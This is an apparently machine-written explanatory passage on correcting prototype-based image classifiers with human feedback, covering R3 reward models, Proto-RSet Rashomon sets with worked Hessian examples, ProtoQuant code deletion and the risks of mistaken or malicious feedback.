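ProtoPDebug needs a person to look at every prototype in every round. The R3 framework instead trains a separate reward model on people's ratings to predict how they would rate a prototype. Elhadri and colleagues explain that R3 uses these predictions to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes, and that these three uses give the framework its name.

A trained reward model can rate prototypes that nobody has seen, so human effort depends on how many ratings the reward model needs, not on the number of prototypes or training rounds. R3 also suits prototypes that are merely poor, because a rating can show degrees of quality, unlike a choice between "forbid" and "keep".

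However, the ratings measure what people like, which may differ from what identifies a species. If people give high ratings to sharp pictures of heads, the reward model will score head prototypes highly even for two species that differ only in their wings. Elhadri and colleagues cite R3 when they warn that human feedback can lower accuracy if a network's features do not match human intuition. A builder can detect such a drop by measuring validation accuracy after each of the three steps. It also makes sense to test the reward model on human ratings held out from its training, since a model that cannot predict them should not be used to choose prototypes.

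### ProtoRSet: choosing among models that are equally good

Retraining after each correction is slow, and a doctor who rejects a prototype usually needs a machine-learning expert to do it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, which avoids retraining by finding many good ProtoPNets in advance and letting the user choose among them. The Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest. If any of them does not use the rejected prototype, the user can switch to it.

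Such a set is easy to describe when the backbone and prototypes stay fixed and only the last layer varies. Let w be the list of last-layer weights, L(w) the training loss and w* the weights with the lowest loss. Since the loss is convex, it is shaped like a bowl around w*, and a standard approximation gives:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The Rashomon set is then every w for which the last term is at most θ, which forms an ellipsoid centred on w*. Storing w* and H is enough to represent infinitely many last layers.

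To reject prototype j, a program sets its weight to zero and adjusts the others to raise the loss as little as possible. If the prototype has a single weight, the smallest possible increase is:

increase = (w*_j)² / (2 (H⁻¹)_jj)

If the smallest loss increase from removing a prototype, after adjusting the other weights, is at most θ, the Rashomon set contains a model without that prototype. Consider a network with two prototypes that often appear together. Their weights are 1.2 and 1.0, and the Hessian H of the loss has 0.02 on its diagonal and 0.015 elsewhere. Deleting only the first prototype raises the loss by 0.0144. Also raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces the increase to 0.0063. With θ = 0.01, the adjusted model is in the Rashomon set, but the model without the adjustment is not.

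A user can also keep a prototype by requiring its weight to exceed some minimum. This is another simple constraint on w, so a program can find the best permitted model without going back to the training images. The size of H limits the method. For ProtoPNet's full last layer on birds, H would have 160 billion entries. If each prototype affects only its own species, H has 4 million, which is manageable.

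Donnelly and colleagues demonstrate Proto-RSet by removing an artificial bias from a bird classifier and correcting a skin-cancer classifier. They say users can make corrections in real time while the framework guarantees performance on the training set.

That guarantee is less reassuring for a strong shortcut than for a redundant prototype. When a shortcut works perfectly on the training images, removing it may raise the training loss by more than θ, in which case the set contains no model without it. A larger θ would include such a model but weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also concerns images that share the bias, so only a test on images without the shortcut can show whether the correction helped. If the remaining prototypes are poor, the user needs new ones, and changing the last layer cannot create them.

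### Deleting codes from ProtoQuant

ProtoQuant, which matches patches to a shared codebook, should also allow quick corrections. Janusz and colleagues say that practitioners can neutralise individual codes without retraining, but they did not ask anyone to find and delete a bad code. Their pruning experiment does not test correction either. Accuracy fell by 20 points when each species kept only ten codes, but removing a few bad codes from several thousand would probably lower it much less.

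Deleting a bad code from the codebook can let its shortcut return through a similar code, so setting the bad code's class weights to zero may be safer. Suppose a coloured patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a bad code and 0.7 to a neighbouring code, and ignore all other codes. With the softmax at α = 0.1, the bad code gets 88% of the match and its neighbour gets 12%. Setting the bad code's class weights to zero leaves these shares unchanged, so 88% of the match no longer affects the class scores. Deleting the code gives its neighbour 100% of the match, and the classifier may then use the same shortcut through the neighbour.

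The same problem affects Janusz and colleagues' claim that removing codes no class uses leaves every prediction identical. Under their softmax formula, this is true only if the removed codes still count when the program calculates the shares. It is safer to keep these codes and set their weights to zero.

### When feedback does harm

A person can reject a prototype that is useful but not intuitive. In the hip X-rays, the most important prototype for fractures highlights the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in this region may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which make a fracture more plausible. A reviewer who expected to see the break might delete the prototype and lose real evidence. But even a surgeon may not be able to tell whether such a prototype reflects disease or a shortcut, and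 Nauta and colleagues leave the question open.

Whether evidence is legitimate can also depend on the network's purpose. A patient's immobility helps predict a hip fracture, but it is a poor basis for the network's prediction if doctors want an independent reading of the bone, since they already know the patient cannot walk.

One mistaken annotation can affect every class. If someone marks a bird's grey wing as background for all classes, ProtoPDebug will push every species' prototypes away from grey wings. Requiring eight of ten people to agree guards against individual carelessness, but not against a misconception that most of them share. Deliberately false feedback is more dangerous, because an attacker could forbid the features a diagnosis depends on. Bontempelli and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted annotators. A builder should also keep the earlier version of the network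 and compare the two on images not used in the correction.

Some prototypes mix concepts, so a reviewer can neither keep nor delete them without a loss. The ankle prototype for casts and splints also responded to soft tissue in a few images. Keeping it preserves the shortcut, while deleting it discards whatever the soft tissue contributed. Elhadri and colleagues note that both ProtoPDebug and R3 need prototypes that each represent one clear concept, because people cannot judge a mixture reliably. The 20% rule for skin lesions has the same weakness, since it could delete a prototype that appeared outside the coloured patches four times out of five.

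Splitting a mixed prototype would avoid the choice. *Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, which uses feedback to adapt and split prototypes until they match a user's own concepts. It was tested on artificial birds and in a user study with real birds, cars and pets, and it reportedly makes the concepts more consistent without reducing accuracy. A cast and soft tissue could then become separate prototypes, and a doctor could reject only the cast.
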